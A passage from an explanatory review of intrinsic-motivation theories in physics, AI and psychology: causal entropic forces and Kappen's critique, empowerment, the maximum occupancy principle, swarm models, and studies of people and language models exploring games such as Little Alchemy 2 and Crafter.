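| Next to the centre | 8 | 2.97 bits | 2.00 bits |
| End | 5 | 2.29 bits | 1.58 bits |

A causal entropic force would push the robot towards the centre. The push would be stronger from the end cell, where one step inwards gains 0.68 bits, than from the next cell, where it gains 0.20 bits. Empowerment also favours the centre, but its values are lower because it counts only the cells where the robot can end up, not the different paths to them.

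### The four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer began with a particle in a two-dimensional box and applied the force to its motion in both dimensions. The particle moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. They note that random motion alone would have shifted the particle's average position towards the centre but left its most likely position where it started.

In a second simulation, a cart carried a pole that started out hanging straight down, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its later movements. They compare the small wobbles of the balanced pole to the swaying of a standing person, and describe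 balancing a pole on a cart as a standard model of walking on two legs.

Wissner-Gross and Freer based a third simulation on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc lay inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. Another small disc, which could serve as a tool, lay outside. The force acted on the large disc, which bumped into the tool and sent it into the tube, where it knocked the other disc loose. The large disc could then push the released disc around, which they call a sort of "play".

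The last simulation imitated experiments in which two animals must pull on a rope together to bring an object within reach. Two discs were in separate compartments, each with a lightweight handle. A string connected the handles and ran around a movable bar that held a third disc, out of reach of the other two. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling at the same time was much more effective than pulling separately. They started the discs at different positions, so that one could lose the string if they did not coordinate. The discs first lined up, then pushed down on their handles together and brought the third disc to where both could push it around.

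A force acted on each disc independently, but both forces were calculated from the diversity of paths over the whole system, so both pushed toward increasing the same quantity. This makes the discs' cooperation less surprising than cooperation between two animals, each of which may want the food for itself. Shah and colleagues' egoistic pendulums were not driven to increase a shared quantity, and a much stronger pendulum tended to dominate.

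As far as Wissner-Gross and Freer knew, no simple physical process had passed such tests of animal cognition before. They concluded that causal entropic forces might be the basis for a general, potentially universal model of adaptive behaviour. An agent that keeps many paths open is ready for changes in its surroundings, which could help it survive.

Wissner-Gross and Freer found that interesting behaviour arose in all four systems when two conditions held. The characteristic energy of the force, k_B T_c, had to be larger than the energy of the system's own movements, and the horizon had to be longer than the time those movements take. For the pole, the energy had to exceed what it takes to lift the pole from hanging to upright, and the horizon had to exceed the time the pole needs to swing through a half-circle under gravity. Both conditions are reasonable, but setting the parameters to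 meet them requires knowing roughly how much energy and time the solution takes. Empowerment has a similar problem with its horizon.

### Why the force might be zero

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a short response to the proposal, argues that the formula cannot explain the simpler simulations. A computer simulates motion in small time steps. In each step, the system makes a predictable change, due to gravity for instance, plus a random one that follows a bell curve. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, and gravity shifts the curve without changing its width. If the noise is the same everywhere, each step therefore adds the same entropy, whether the pole is hanging or upright. All states then have the same path entropy, so the force, which depends on differences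 in path entropy between states, is zero.

The second formula for the force gives the same result. A first kick to the left is as likely as an equally strong first kick to the right. If all the later kicks are the same in both paths, the paths have the same probability and so the same weight. The first kicks therefore cancel in pairs and average to zero.

The force on the five-cell line arose only because the robot had fewer moves to choose from at the ends, so its steps were less random there. Suppose the robot instead always draws left, stay or right with equal probability, and bounces back if it hits a wall. If a bounce counts as a different event from staying put, each step adds 1.58 bits in every cell, and the path entropy is 3.17 bits everywhere. If only the robot's location counts, a bounce is the same as staying put, and the path entropy in the end cells falls to 2.06 bits.

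Wissner-Gross and Freer define a path by both position and momentum. This makes a bounce distinguishable, because a particle reverses direction when it hits the wall. Kappen makes a similar point about elastic walls, from which a particle bounces without losing energy. Each path that bounces is a mirror image of one that would have continued through the wall, so bouncing does not change the entropy.

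Absorbing walls, by contrast, would end any path that touches them. Near such a wall, paths that begin with a kick away from it would be more likely to survive, so the average kick would point away from the wall. Kappen accepts that this could produce a force, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. He adds that Wissner-Gross and Freer explicitly describe the collisions as elastic in all their examples. Their derivation does assign zero probability to paths outside the permitted region, which is consistent with either kind of wall.

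Kappen allows another possible exception for the tool and cooperation puzzles. If the calculation left out parts of the system, the next state would not depend only on the observed present state, and the entropies of the steps would not add up in the same way. But Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure path diversity over all parts of the system. Their explanation of the tool puzzle has a separate problem, because the random kicks act only on the large disc. The other discs move only when something hits them, so their paths follow from the large disc's path. Releasing the disc from the tube therefore sets another object in motion but adds no uncertainty to the whole system's path.

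Making the time steps smaller doesn't fix the formula, because path entropy has no finite value as the steps shrink toward zero. Kappen suggests that relative entropy, which measures how much the probabilities of the paths differ from those in a reference system, could vary between states and might produce the missing force. That force would depend on the reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

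Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply, but a later simulation suggests how a program could produce a force anyway. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) applied a causal entropic force to a swarm. They approximated the probability of each path by how widely the positions along it were spread out, and weighted the first kick by the logarithm of this spread. Obstacles reduce the spread of nearby paths even if the noise is the same everywhere, so the kicks no longer cancel. A measure of spread could also favour an upright pole, because a small kick can make it fall a long way in either direction.

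Kappen's objection therefore holds against the theory as Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote it, at least for the particle and the pole. The simulations were not necessarily faulty, but the behaviour may have come from the treatment of the walls, or from an estimate that measured something other than path entropy, such as spread. In either case, the simulations' success is not evidence for the formula.

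### A theory of intelligence?

Wissner-Gross made much larger claims in interviews than in the journal. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes him calling the work a "grand unified theory of intelligence". He said that Entropica, the software that ran the simulations, needed no explicit goal and determined its own objective, which is a strong form of the sufficiency claim. Other scientists interviewed for the article were interested but more careful. Simon DeDeo, who studies biological and social systems, called the paper provocative and an honest attempt at big questions. The computer scientist Jeff Clune had reservations, though he thought they might be due to differences in jargon.

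The harshest criticism came from the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *The New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball first defended the work against them, then partly changed his mind. According to Ball's *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), one of their complaints was that the physics was made up, because real particles do not behave as though they could look ahead. Ball disagrees, arguing that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed a different rule and learn from the answer which features of the real rule matter.

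Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) takes a position between the two, calling the models suggestive but saying they give no evidence that such a force exists. The lack of evidence matters less if an agent's brain or program produces the behaviour by predicting its future, as Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest it might. But then the claim is about psychology or computer science, and people who study animals or build robots would need to test it.

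Davis told Ball that the disagreement was partly between disciplines. A physicist may admire a short equation whose results resemble a simple form of intelligence. Psychologists and AI researchers want a theory that explains more or solves harder problems than its rivals, and Davis said they care very little whether it is short. By that standard, the four simulations achieved little, since engineers already had good methods for balancing poles.

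Ball came to agree with Marcus and Davis about a promotional video for Entropica, by then also the name of Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video claimed that the software could earn money by trading stocks without being told to, and compared the cooperating discs to cooperating animals. Ball could not tell whether Entropica had made real money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market. He also noticed that Wissner-Gross's hypothesis about intelligent behaviour in humans and other animals could mean either that animals do act like this or only that a simple model can produce behaviour that looks similar.

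Other critics complained that the experimenters had supplied the meaning by labelling the discs "tool" and "food". The simulation contained only colliding discs, and different labels would have made the same collisions look like billiards. The complaint is slightly unfair, because Wissner-Gross and Freer copied the puzzle layouts from real animal experiments and did not invent a story afterwards. But in the puzzles they chose, the expected solution also gives the animal something new to push around. A hungry crow eats the food it retrieves, so it can no longer play with it. A stronger test would include puzzles whose solution leaves fewer paths open, to see where the theory's predictions differ from the animals' behaviour.

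Canessa (2013) also disputed priority, saying in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that he had published the main relations between force and entropy about a decade earlier, in a simpler model.

### Coins that toss themselves

Path entropy and empowerment are often highest in the same states, as they are on the five-cell line, but only path entropy increases with randomness that an agent can't control. Suppose a machine in the robot's room tosses ten coins every minute. If the coins are part of the system, each round of tosses adds 10 bits of path entropy but nothing to the robot's empowerment, because the robot can't influence how the coins land.

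If the robot could turn the machine on and off, a drive for path entropy would give it a reason to turn the machine on and leave it running. A drive for empowerment would give it a reason to stay near the switch, which would add at most about 1 bit of empowerment, but no reason to prefer either setting. A designer could avoid this problem by treating the coins as part of the environment, since the formula for path entropy counts only the system's own paths. But then the designer, rather than the drive, has to determine which kinds of variety matter.

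The two measures also differ when nothing is random. A robot whose moves always succeed can have high empowerment, but if it follows a fixed rule, it has only one possible path and its path entropy is zero.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, found a mathematical connection between empowerment and causal entropic forcing. They generalized empowerment so that an agent can act for some number of steps, wait, and then observe a stretch of the resulting path instead of only its end. If the agent acts once, at the start, and observes everything that follows, the result is a controlled version of causal entropic forcing, which they call "kicked". It measures how much of the variety in the path comes from the agent's kick.

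For small actions, the value depends on how strongly the system amplifies a push, compared with a fixed level of noise. An upright pole amplifies a push greatly, since the slightest nudge determines which way it falls. Tiomkin and colleagues used their method to build a controller that balances an inverted pendulum without a reward. The kicked version can differ between states even where the noise is the same everywhere. Kappen's objection therefore doesn't apply to it, but only because it measures control.

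Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as maximizing the variety of an agent's observations under the constraint that they remain predictable from its actions. The coin machine fails this constraint. Kiefer applies the same analysis to the maximum occupancy principle, a later proposal in which varied behaviour is itself the goal.

### Groups that keep their paths open

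Several researchers have used path entropy to explain why animals stay together. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Mann and Garnett (2014) assume that every future path is equally likely. They imagine a group of animals choosing between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but the animals don't know which is which.

Assigning each animal at random to one of the five final options gives it a four-in-five chance of going through the better door. If each door is equally likely to be the better one, the probability that *A* of *N* animals choose the first door is

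P(A) = ½ C(N, A) (4ᴬ + 4ᴺ⁻ᴬ) / 5ᴺ,

where C(N, A) is the number of ways to pick *A* animals out of *N*. With eight animals, the chance that all of them go through the same door is about 17 per cent. If each animal tossed a coin, it would be less than 1 per cent.

Mann and Garnett then let the number of future options grow at random, like a family tree in which each person has an unpredictable number of children. If no branch dies out, an animal that sees *A* others choose one door and *B* choose the other should follow the first group with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). After three animals have gone left and none right, the next should go left with probability 4/5. This resembles Weber's law, the finding in psychology that people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences. If branches can die out, the pressure to stay together is stronger, because one of the doors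 may leave no future options.

These predictions are definite, and Mann and Garnett note that they fit earlier observations, such as fish staying in a group when choosing among three routes. But the cohesion in their model comes from uncertainty about which door is better. Once that is settled, the model assigns each animal to a path independently, and animals share a door only because more paths lie behind it. Real animals that don't know which door is better can't coordinate in this way without watching one another. Mann and Garnett suggest that animals evolved social rules that have the same effect. Other explanations are possible, since it also makes sense for an animal to copy others if it thinks those others may have noticed a predator or food.

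Hornischer and colleagues simulated a swarm of 800 agents on a flat surface and varied the length of the hypothetical paths the agents used to look ahead. With short paths, the agents were scattered at random. With longer ones, they formed short chains, then a labyrinth, then a network of cells. The changes began when the paths became long enough for those of neighbouring agents to overlap.

Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, produced flocks instead. Each agent could go straight at one of three speeds or turn left or right. It predicted what it would see after each possible sequence of up to six moves, assuming the others would continue in a straight line. It then made whichever next move led to the greatest variety of views. Fast agents that turned moderately formed dense, aligned flocks like those of birds. With other speeds and turning angles, the groups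 were disordered or circled like some insects and fish.

In one variation, Turner made the agents' predictions about their neighbours slightly uncertain. Alignment improved, and it was best when the uncertainty roughly matched how much the neighbours varied their direction. At that level, the remaining disorder in the largest group was about half what it had been without uncertainty. A rule that told each agent to copy its neighbours' direction would give no reason to expect this improvement. Turner's measure differs slightly from causal path entropy. It counts the views along all the paths an agent could choose, so it doesn't need random motion and Kappen's objection doesn't apply. The two swarms behaved differently partly because their designers chose different things for the agents to keep varied.

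Patterns of this kind can also appear without foresight. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) simulates agents that wander at random on a square grid, avoid occupied squares and stop while they are touching at least two others. The agents gather into long chains. A connected cluster stretches from one side of the grid to the other when they occupy about 46 per cent of the squares, compared with about 59 per cent when agents are placed at random and don't move. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force that emerges from the local rules. The agents never estimate their future paths, so despite its title the study does not test causal entropic forces. It does show that researchers can't infer a drive for future options from self-organization alone.

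## The maximum occupancy principle: varied behaviour as the goal

A robot that maximizes empowerment on the nine tiles goes to the centre and stays there, never using the options it has. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a drive to use them, called the maximum occupancy principle. Agents that follow it try to act in as many ways and visit as many states as they can over the long run. Food and survival matter because an agent can't move if it starves or do anything new if it dies.

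This reverses the common view that curiosity evolved because exploring leads to food and other rewards. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that newborns move their limbs without intending to and that infants babble with their voices and hands. They also think designers choose rewards for machines rather arbitrarily. For example, the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner could reward the weight or volume of dust it collects, or its energy efficiency.

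### The objective

An agent that starts in state *s* tries to maximize

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum runs over all future steps *t*, E is the average over the paths the agent might take, and γ is the discount. H(A|sₜ) is the action entropy, which is high when the agent's next action is hard to predict. H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the state entropy, the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each counts. In a world where every action has a certain result, the state entropy is zero and β makes no difference. Causal path entropy assumes random drifting, but here the agent chooses its own policy and can make it as varied as it likes.

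Entropy follows from requiring occupancy to add up over time. Suppose an agent makes a move of probability 1/2 and then one of probability 1/4, giving a path of probability 1/8. The gain from the path should equal the sum of the gains from its moves, and rarer moves should bring larger gains. Defining the gain as −log₂ *p* meets both requirements, since the moves gain 1 and 2 and the path gains 3. Defining it as 1/*p* also rewards rarer moves more, but the path would gain 8 instead of 2 + 4. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the negative logarithm is the only smooth, decreasing function of probability that adds up in this way on average. The average of −log *p* over all possible moves is their entropy.

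The proof treats an action and its result as one event, which gives both entropies the same weight. Weighting them separately is an additional choice, and most of the simulations set β, the weight on the entropy of results, to zero, so only the variety of actions counted. The proof also assumes that rarity is the right measure of occupancy. Two buttons with the same effect then count as two ways to act, like the nearly identical toothpastes that von Foerster didn't consider a real choice.

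### Why the agent avoids death

Because the objective is a sum over steps, the value of a state depends only on what happens in the next step and on the values of the states that follow. This gives a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning in Markov decision processes:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{[β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V*(s′)] / α}.

The outer sum runs over the actions available in *s*, and the inner one over the possible next states. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its term in the outer sum. A program can start by guessing that every state has a value of zero, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges to the optimal values. Empowerment has no such equation, because the mutual information of a whole path is not the sum of the mutual information of its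 steps.

A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, and that action has only one result, so its value is ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible. Suppose a living agent has three actions, two that leave it where it is and one that kills it. With α = 1 and β = 0, its value satisfies V = ln(2e^(γV) + 1). If γ is 0.5, it takes the fatal action 17 per cent of the time, because that action adds variety to its behaviour and future value is heavily discounted. The probability falls to about one in a thousand if γ is 0.9, and to about one in 10³⁰ if γ is 0.99.

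The agent therefore avoids death without a separate instruction, but only as strongly as it values its future. It never completely rules out an available action. If no state is fatal and every state offers the same number of actions with deterministic results, all states have the same value and the best policy is a random walk. Kappen objected to causal entropic forces on the same basis.

### Mice, poles and pets

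Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first simulated an agent in four connected rooms, each a five-by-five grid of cells with food in one corner. The agent could step in eight directions or stay put. It lost one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100 units, and died when it ran out. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to the food. When it had enough, it wandered through all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless the food supplied very little energy. An agent that moved at random starved before visiting much of the rooms.

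For comparison, they also built a survival agent, which got a reward for each step it stayed alive and a tiny bonus for eating. It chose its actions at random 45 per cent of the time, the highest rate at which it still lived as long as the occupancy agent. It spent most of its time near one food source. The survival agent acted randomly at the same rate whatever its energy, whereas the occupancy agent varied its actions only when it was safe to.

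In a second world, a mouse had to leave its home to eat while a cat chased it. The occupancy-driven mouse received no reward for eating or escaping, but it often lured the cat around an obstacle and then reached the food while the cat was out of the way. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a survival-driven mouse went clockwise in up to 90 per cent of its circuits. When the occupancy-driven mouse had plenty of energy, it ran from the cat, but when it was close to starving, it risked being caught.

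Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also returned to the pole on a cart. The cart "died" if it reached the end of its track or if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. A survival agent held the pole nearly upright, the position farthest from death. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which they call "dancing", and moved along much more of the track. An empowerment agent kept the pole near the top, as in earlier experiments. In the four rooms, an empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

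The comparison with empowerment is less informative than it looks. The occupancy agent maximizes variety, so we would expect its behaviour to be more varied. It also had a longer horizon. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, while the occupancy agent's discount factor of 0.99 gives substantial weight to about the next 100 steps. Some of the difference in behaviour may come from the horizon rather than from what each agent maximizes.

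The method also worked for a simulated four-legged robot, which has too many joints for an exact calculation. The robot died if its body got too low or too high. The researchers trained it using a standard learning program that already favoured varied actions, with all rewards set to zero, and it learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin. When they gave it a limited energy store and put food some distance away, it walked directly to the food and then roamed more freely.

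When the researchers made movement in one of the four rooms random, agents that gave positive weight (β) to state entropy were drawn to that room. A drive for path entropy would similarly favour a machine that tosses coins. Agents with longer time horizons spent less time in the room because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

State entropy also produced what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. An agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a pet. With β at zero, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because working the lever was just another action. With β equal to α, it left the fence open nearly all the time, even though this made its own actions less varied. The pet's freedom counted only because the pet moved at random, which made the next state harder to predict. If the pet had walked a fixed route, freeing it would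 have added no state entropy, and the agent would have had no such reason to let it out.

### Is staying alive a hidden goal?

Kiefer argues that occupancy-driven agents avoid death only because the simulations make death uneventful. When a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter disperses into a state of higher entropy. Other things being equal, an agent that wanted entropy of any kind should favour this. For example, suppose a living agent has nine actions with fully predictable results, which are worth ln 9, or 2.20, per step. If its dead body changed at random among ten equally likely states, and state entropy had the same weight as action entropy, being dead would be worth ln 10, or 2.30, per step.

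Setting β to zero avoids this result, since a corpse takes no actions however much it changes. Kiefer replies that this depends on a prior decision about which events count as the agent's actions and which as states, and that only an agent that continues to exist can act. Such agents must therefore maximize entropy under the constraint that they continue to exist, with enough control over their surroundings to do so.

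A variant tested by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues supports Kiefer's point that the details matter. They measured how close the agent came to choosing equally among its available actions, instead of measuring entropy itself. A dead agent with only one action does this perfectly, so death was as good as life by this measure, and the simulated agent soon died. They reject the measure because it ignores how many actions are available. That reason is sensible, but it means the "survival instinct" depends on a particular way of measuring variety.

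The constraint makes the agent's own activity the source of entropy that matters, and this preference about the future doesn't follow from entropy alone. It doesn't make survival the agent's final goal. An agent with that goal holds the pole upright and stays near the food, while the occupancy agent takes risks for the sake of variety. But variety of action is also a final goal, even if it isn't a task such as collecting dust. The principle therefore replaces many specific goals with one very general goal, and doesn't show that an agent can do without goals.

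### Food that may not be there

In these simulations the agents knew the full state of their world. Kiefer wondered whether they would do as well in less predictable surroundings. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to worlds that an agent can only partly observe. The agent lived on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. At each step in the main version, a full source had a 20 per cent chance of emptying and an empty one had the same chance of refilling. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it.

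The agent kept a belief about each source, meaning a probability that it was full. If it left a source that it knew was full, this probability fell to 80 per cent after one step and 68 per cent after two, and gradually approached 50 per cent. The Bellman equation keeps its form, but the value now depends on the belief *b* as well as the observable state:

V*(s, b) = ln Σₐ exp[β H(S′, B′|s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′, b′|s, b, a) V*(s′, b′)].

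Here α is 1, and B′ is the agent's next belief. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero and rounded beliefs to the nearest tenth, filling in the values between, to keep the calculation manageable. The agent could store 30 units of energy. Above about 15 units it wandered and often switched between the sources, and below that it headed for food.

The researchers compared the occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach preferred states and reduce their uncertainty. The active inference agent's only preference was not to run out of energy, and the researchers could adjust how random its choices were. At a randomness setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. It spent 26 per cent of its time on a source, compared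 with 41 per cent for the other agent. An empowerment agent stayed around one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

The least random active inference agents lived about 4,900 steps on average, roughly nine times as long as the most random ones, by settling at one source and hardly leaving it. The occupancy agent's lifespan was near the lower end of this range. The comparison depends on the penalty for death in active inference. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it at 100, although the preferences they had given the agent implied about 1,382. With the higher penalty, the agents survived far longer but used much less of the grid. With no penalty, starving was the better option for many of them.

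Mylonas and Moreno-Bote agree with Kiefer that active inference makes the survival constraint explicit while the occupancy principle leaves it implicit. They see an advantage in not having to specify preferences, and report that they did not tune the occupancy agent to get this behaviour.

An agent that checks a food source learns something, but it checks only because it needs the food. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that varied behaviour can be a poor way to learn. In one example, a world of five states, only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. With equal weights on action and state entropy, every optimal policy that depends only on the current state takes that action one time in three. Empowerment does worse in another example, where the best policies always skip an inspection to keep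 control of a display. These worlds are invented, but they count against the suggestion by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues that the maximum occupancy principle accounts for curiosity, since the principle's formula has no term for what an agent learns.

### What the designer supplies

The occupancy simulations support the sufficiency claim better than pole balancing does. The same rule produced wandering, detours around a cat and direct trips to food, and the agent switched between them as its situation changed. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that energy levels and fatal states were critical for interesting behaviour. The designers decided how fast energy ran down, what restored it, what counted as death and which actions were available in each state. A defender can answer that animals face all of these conditions in nature, including the risk of starvation. That answer is fair for the descriptive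 claim, but none of these simulations checked the principle against measurements of animals.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied how much energy the agent in the four rooms could store. It ate often when the store was small and mostly ignored food when the store was large. An agent with an explicit reward for eating produced a very similar curve when they changed how much that reward counted relative to variety. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a reward. The result also suggests that a designer can steer an agent through its energy supply much as through a reward. For example, a designer could get an occupancy-driven vacuum cleaner to clean by letting it recharge only after it had collected dust, but would still have to decide whether to measure the dust by weight or by volume.

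## Tests of empowerment in people and AI agents

The descriptive claim is that intelligent creatures act to keep their options open, which simulated pendulums and mice can't settle. Psychologists have looked for evidence in people who play games or choose between gambles, and computer scientists have measured the empowerment of language models that browse websites. Most of these studies found that the people or programs that did well also had more options, or chose actions that led to more of them.

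This finding has at least three possible explanations. People may value options as an end, or they may have learned that options help them get other things. The options may also be a by-product of competence. Good cooks, for example, can make many dishes from whatever is in the fridge, even if they learned to cook only to feed their families. Only the first explanation involves the kind of drive that researchers build into empowered agents.

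### An alchemy game

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Players get no reward except their discoveries. The game's developer supplied records of 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations over three weeks. The average player made 158 attempts and finished with 51 elements.

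Brändle and colleagues defined the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements that players can make by combining it with others. A human leads to 83 elements and an alien to only one, a UFO. This is a simple count, with no channel capacity. Because players don't know the rules in advance, the researchers trained two neural networks to approximate their intuitions from the meanings of the words. One network estimated whether a combination would work, and the other estimated what it would produce. The empowerment of a combination was then

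E(combination) = P(success) × Σ P(result *i*) × E(*i*).

If a combination has a 50% chance of producing a human and otherwise produces nothing, its empowerment is 0.5 × 83 = 41.5, far more than that of a combination certain to produce an alien.

The main rival explanation was that players try whatever they are most uncertain about. After *T* attempts, an element used *t* times gets an uncertainty score of √(log *T* / (*t* + 1)). After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15, and one used nine times scores 0.68. The researchers compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried instead, and calculated how much weight each score had in predicting the choice.

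| Version of the game | Weight of empowerment | Weight of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy (normal names and pictures) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels (scrambled pictures, made-up names) | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The two smaller versions shared the same hidden rules, and about a hundred people played each. In Tiny Pixels, the preference for empowering elements disappeared. The players may still have wanted options, but they had no way to tell which elements would provide them. The result shows that people need knowledge of the world to act on any such drive.

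A simpler explanation is that players choose combinations they expect to work. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a model based only on expected success also described the choices well. To separate the two explanations, they compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment still helped to predict the choices, but its weight was only 0.08. This figure isn't strictly comparable with 0.38, because it was based on the game's real rules instead of the networks' guesses, but it suggests that much of the apparent preference for empowerment came from choosing combinations that work.

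Players might value options for their own sake or only as a means of finding more elements. A player who wants to collect as many elements as possible has good reason to make a human before an alien, because a human can be used in more combinations. The people who played Tiny Alchemy earned ten cents for each new element, so options were worth money to them, and they behaved much like the unpaid players online. The best evidence that players value options for their own sake is that online players were more likely to continue after creating empowering elements, while recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop. But a collector also has more reason to continue when there is more to find. A better test would be to tell players that their next combination is their last. Options would then be useless for finding more elements, so a player who still preferred the empowering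 combination would seem to value options for their own sake.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had four language models from 2024 play the same game. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found 177. It also gave empowerment more weight than people did, while the other models' weights were close to zero. The researchers had told the models to discover new elements, so o1 had a reason to use empowering elements even if it did not value empowerment for its own sake. The measure also favours skilled players, because the researchers raised an element's empowerment score whenever a combination containing it produced something new.

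### A world without instructions

Little Alchemy 2 offers only one kind of action. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used a richer game, Crafter, in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*. Crafter players explore a Minecraft-like world, where they look for food and water, fight monsters and make tools. For example, a player can collect wood, make a pickaxe from it, and then mine coal. The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. They also trained artificial agents for a million steps each. Some were rewarded for variety in what they encountered, some for novelty, and some for reaching milestones such as making a pickaxe. Another group acted at random.

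Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three measures for every player:

- entropy, which is high if the player spends time in many different situations
- information gain, which is high if the player keeps trying actions that they have rarely tried in that situation
- empowerment, the channel capacity from one action to the next situation, added up over all situations

Adults who reached more milestones scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment. Children who made more progress scored higher on entropy and empowerment but not on information gain, possibly because children tried many actions that had no effect. In an earlier version of the study, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found no consistent link between information gain and progress at any age. The link since found in adults reduces empowerment's advantage over the other measures.

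The correlation is weak evidence of a drive because of how the researchers added up empowerment. They estimated it from what each player had tried, and assumed that untried actions had unpredictable results. A player gets 1 bit for each situation in which they have learned to choose reliably between two results, so twenty such situations give 20 bits. The contents of a player's bag are part of the situation, so every new tool creates new situations that can add to the total. Anyone who makes a lot of progress, for whatever reason, will therefore tend to have a high score.

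Agents trained to seek novelty scored higher on empowerment than the children did, without being rewarded for it, which confirms that a high score doesn't require a drive for empowerment. Adults explored furthest, and beat the agents trained for novelty or variety on every measure of exploration. Agents trained to reach milestones reached about the same average share of them per game as adults, but that measure is close to what they were rewarded for. Lidayan and colleagues take the poorer results of the agents trained for novelty or variety as a sign that people have more effective motives, including empowerment. But the adults also already knew what an axe or a tree is for, and the agents started without that knowledge.

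No agent in the study had empowerment as its goal, because calculating it would have taken too much computing power. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested agents in simpler worlds, giving some a bonus that approximated empowerment on top of a reward for finishing a task. In two worlds, these agents learned faster than agents without the bonus, but in a third they did not. An agent that sought surprises learned fastest in one of the worlds.

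The children may instead have progressed by setting themselves goals. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often also reached more milestones (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is tiny, and keen players may talk more about what they want. But if children explore by setting themselves one small goal after another, they could gain control over the world without any general drive for options.

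### Choosing before the prizes are known

A more direct test is to offer people control and see whether they take it, even if they must give something up for it. Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, asked 133 people with a history of drug or alcohol use to choose between virtual gambling rooms. Each room had two options, and each option produced one of three colours with known probabilities. In some rooms the players could choose between the options, while in others a computer alternated between them. The players learned how much money each colour was worth only after entering a room. The robot on nine tiles faced a similar problem, because it had to choose where to wait before learning which tile would carry the reward.

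A room gives control only if the player can choose freely and the two options tend to produce different colours. Giovanni and Liljeholm measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each option's probabilities with the average of the two:

D = ½ Σ P₁(o) ln [P₁(o) / P*(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) ln [P₂(o) / P*(o)],

where P* is that average and *o* runs over the colours. This equals the mutual information between option and colour when a player picks each option half the time, so it can't exceed the room's one-step empowerment. In the experiment it ranged from zero to 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits.

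The researchers set the prizes so that rooms with free choice, or with more different options, never had a higher expected payoff than the alternatives. People who had stopped using drugs or alcohol at least three months earlier still preferred rooms that gave them control, as healthy volunteers had in earlier studies. People who had used them within the past month showed no such preference. This is one of the few results in which a group of people did not favour control.

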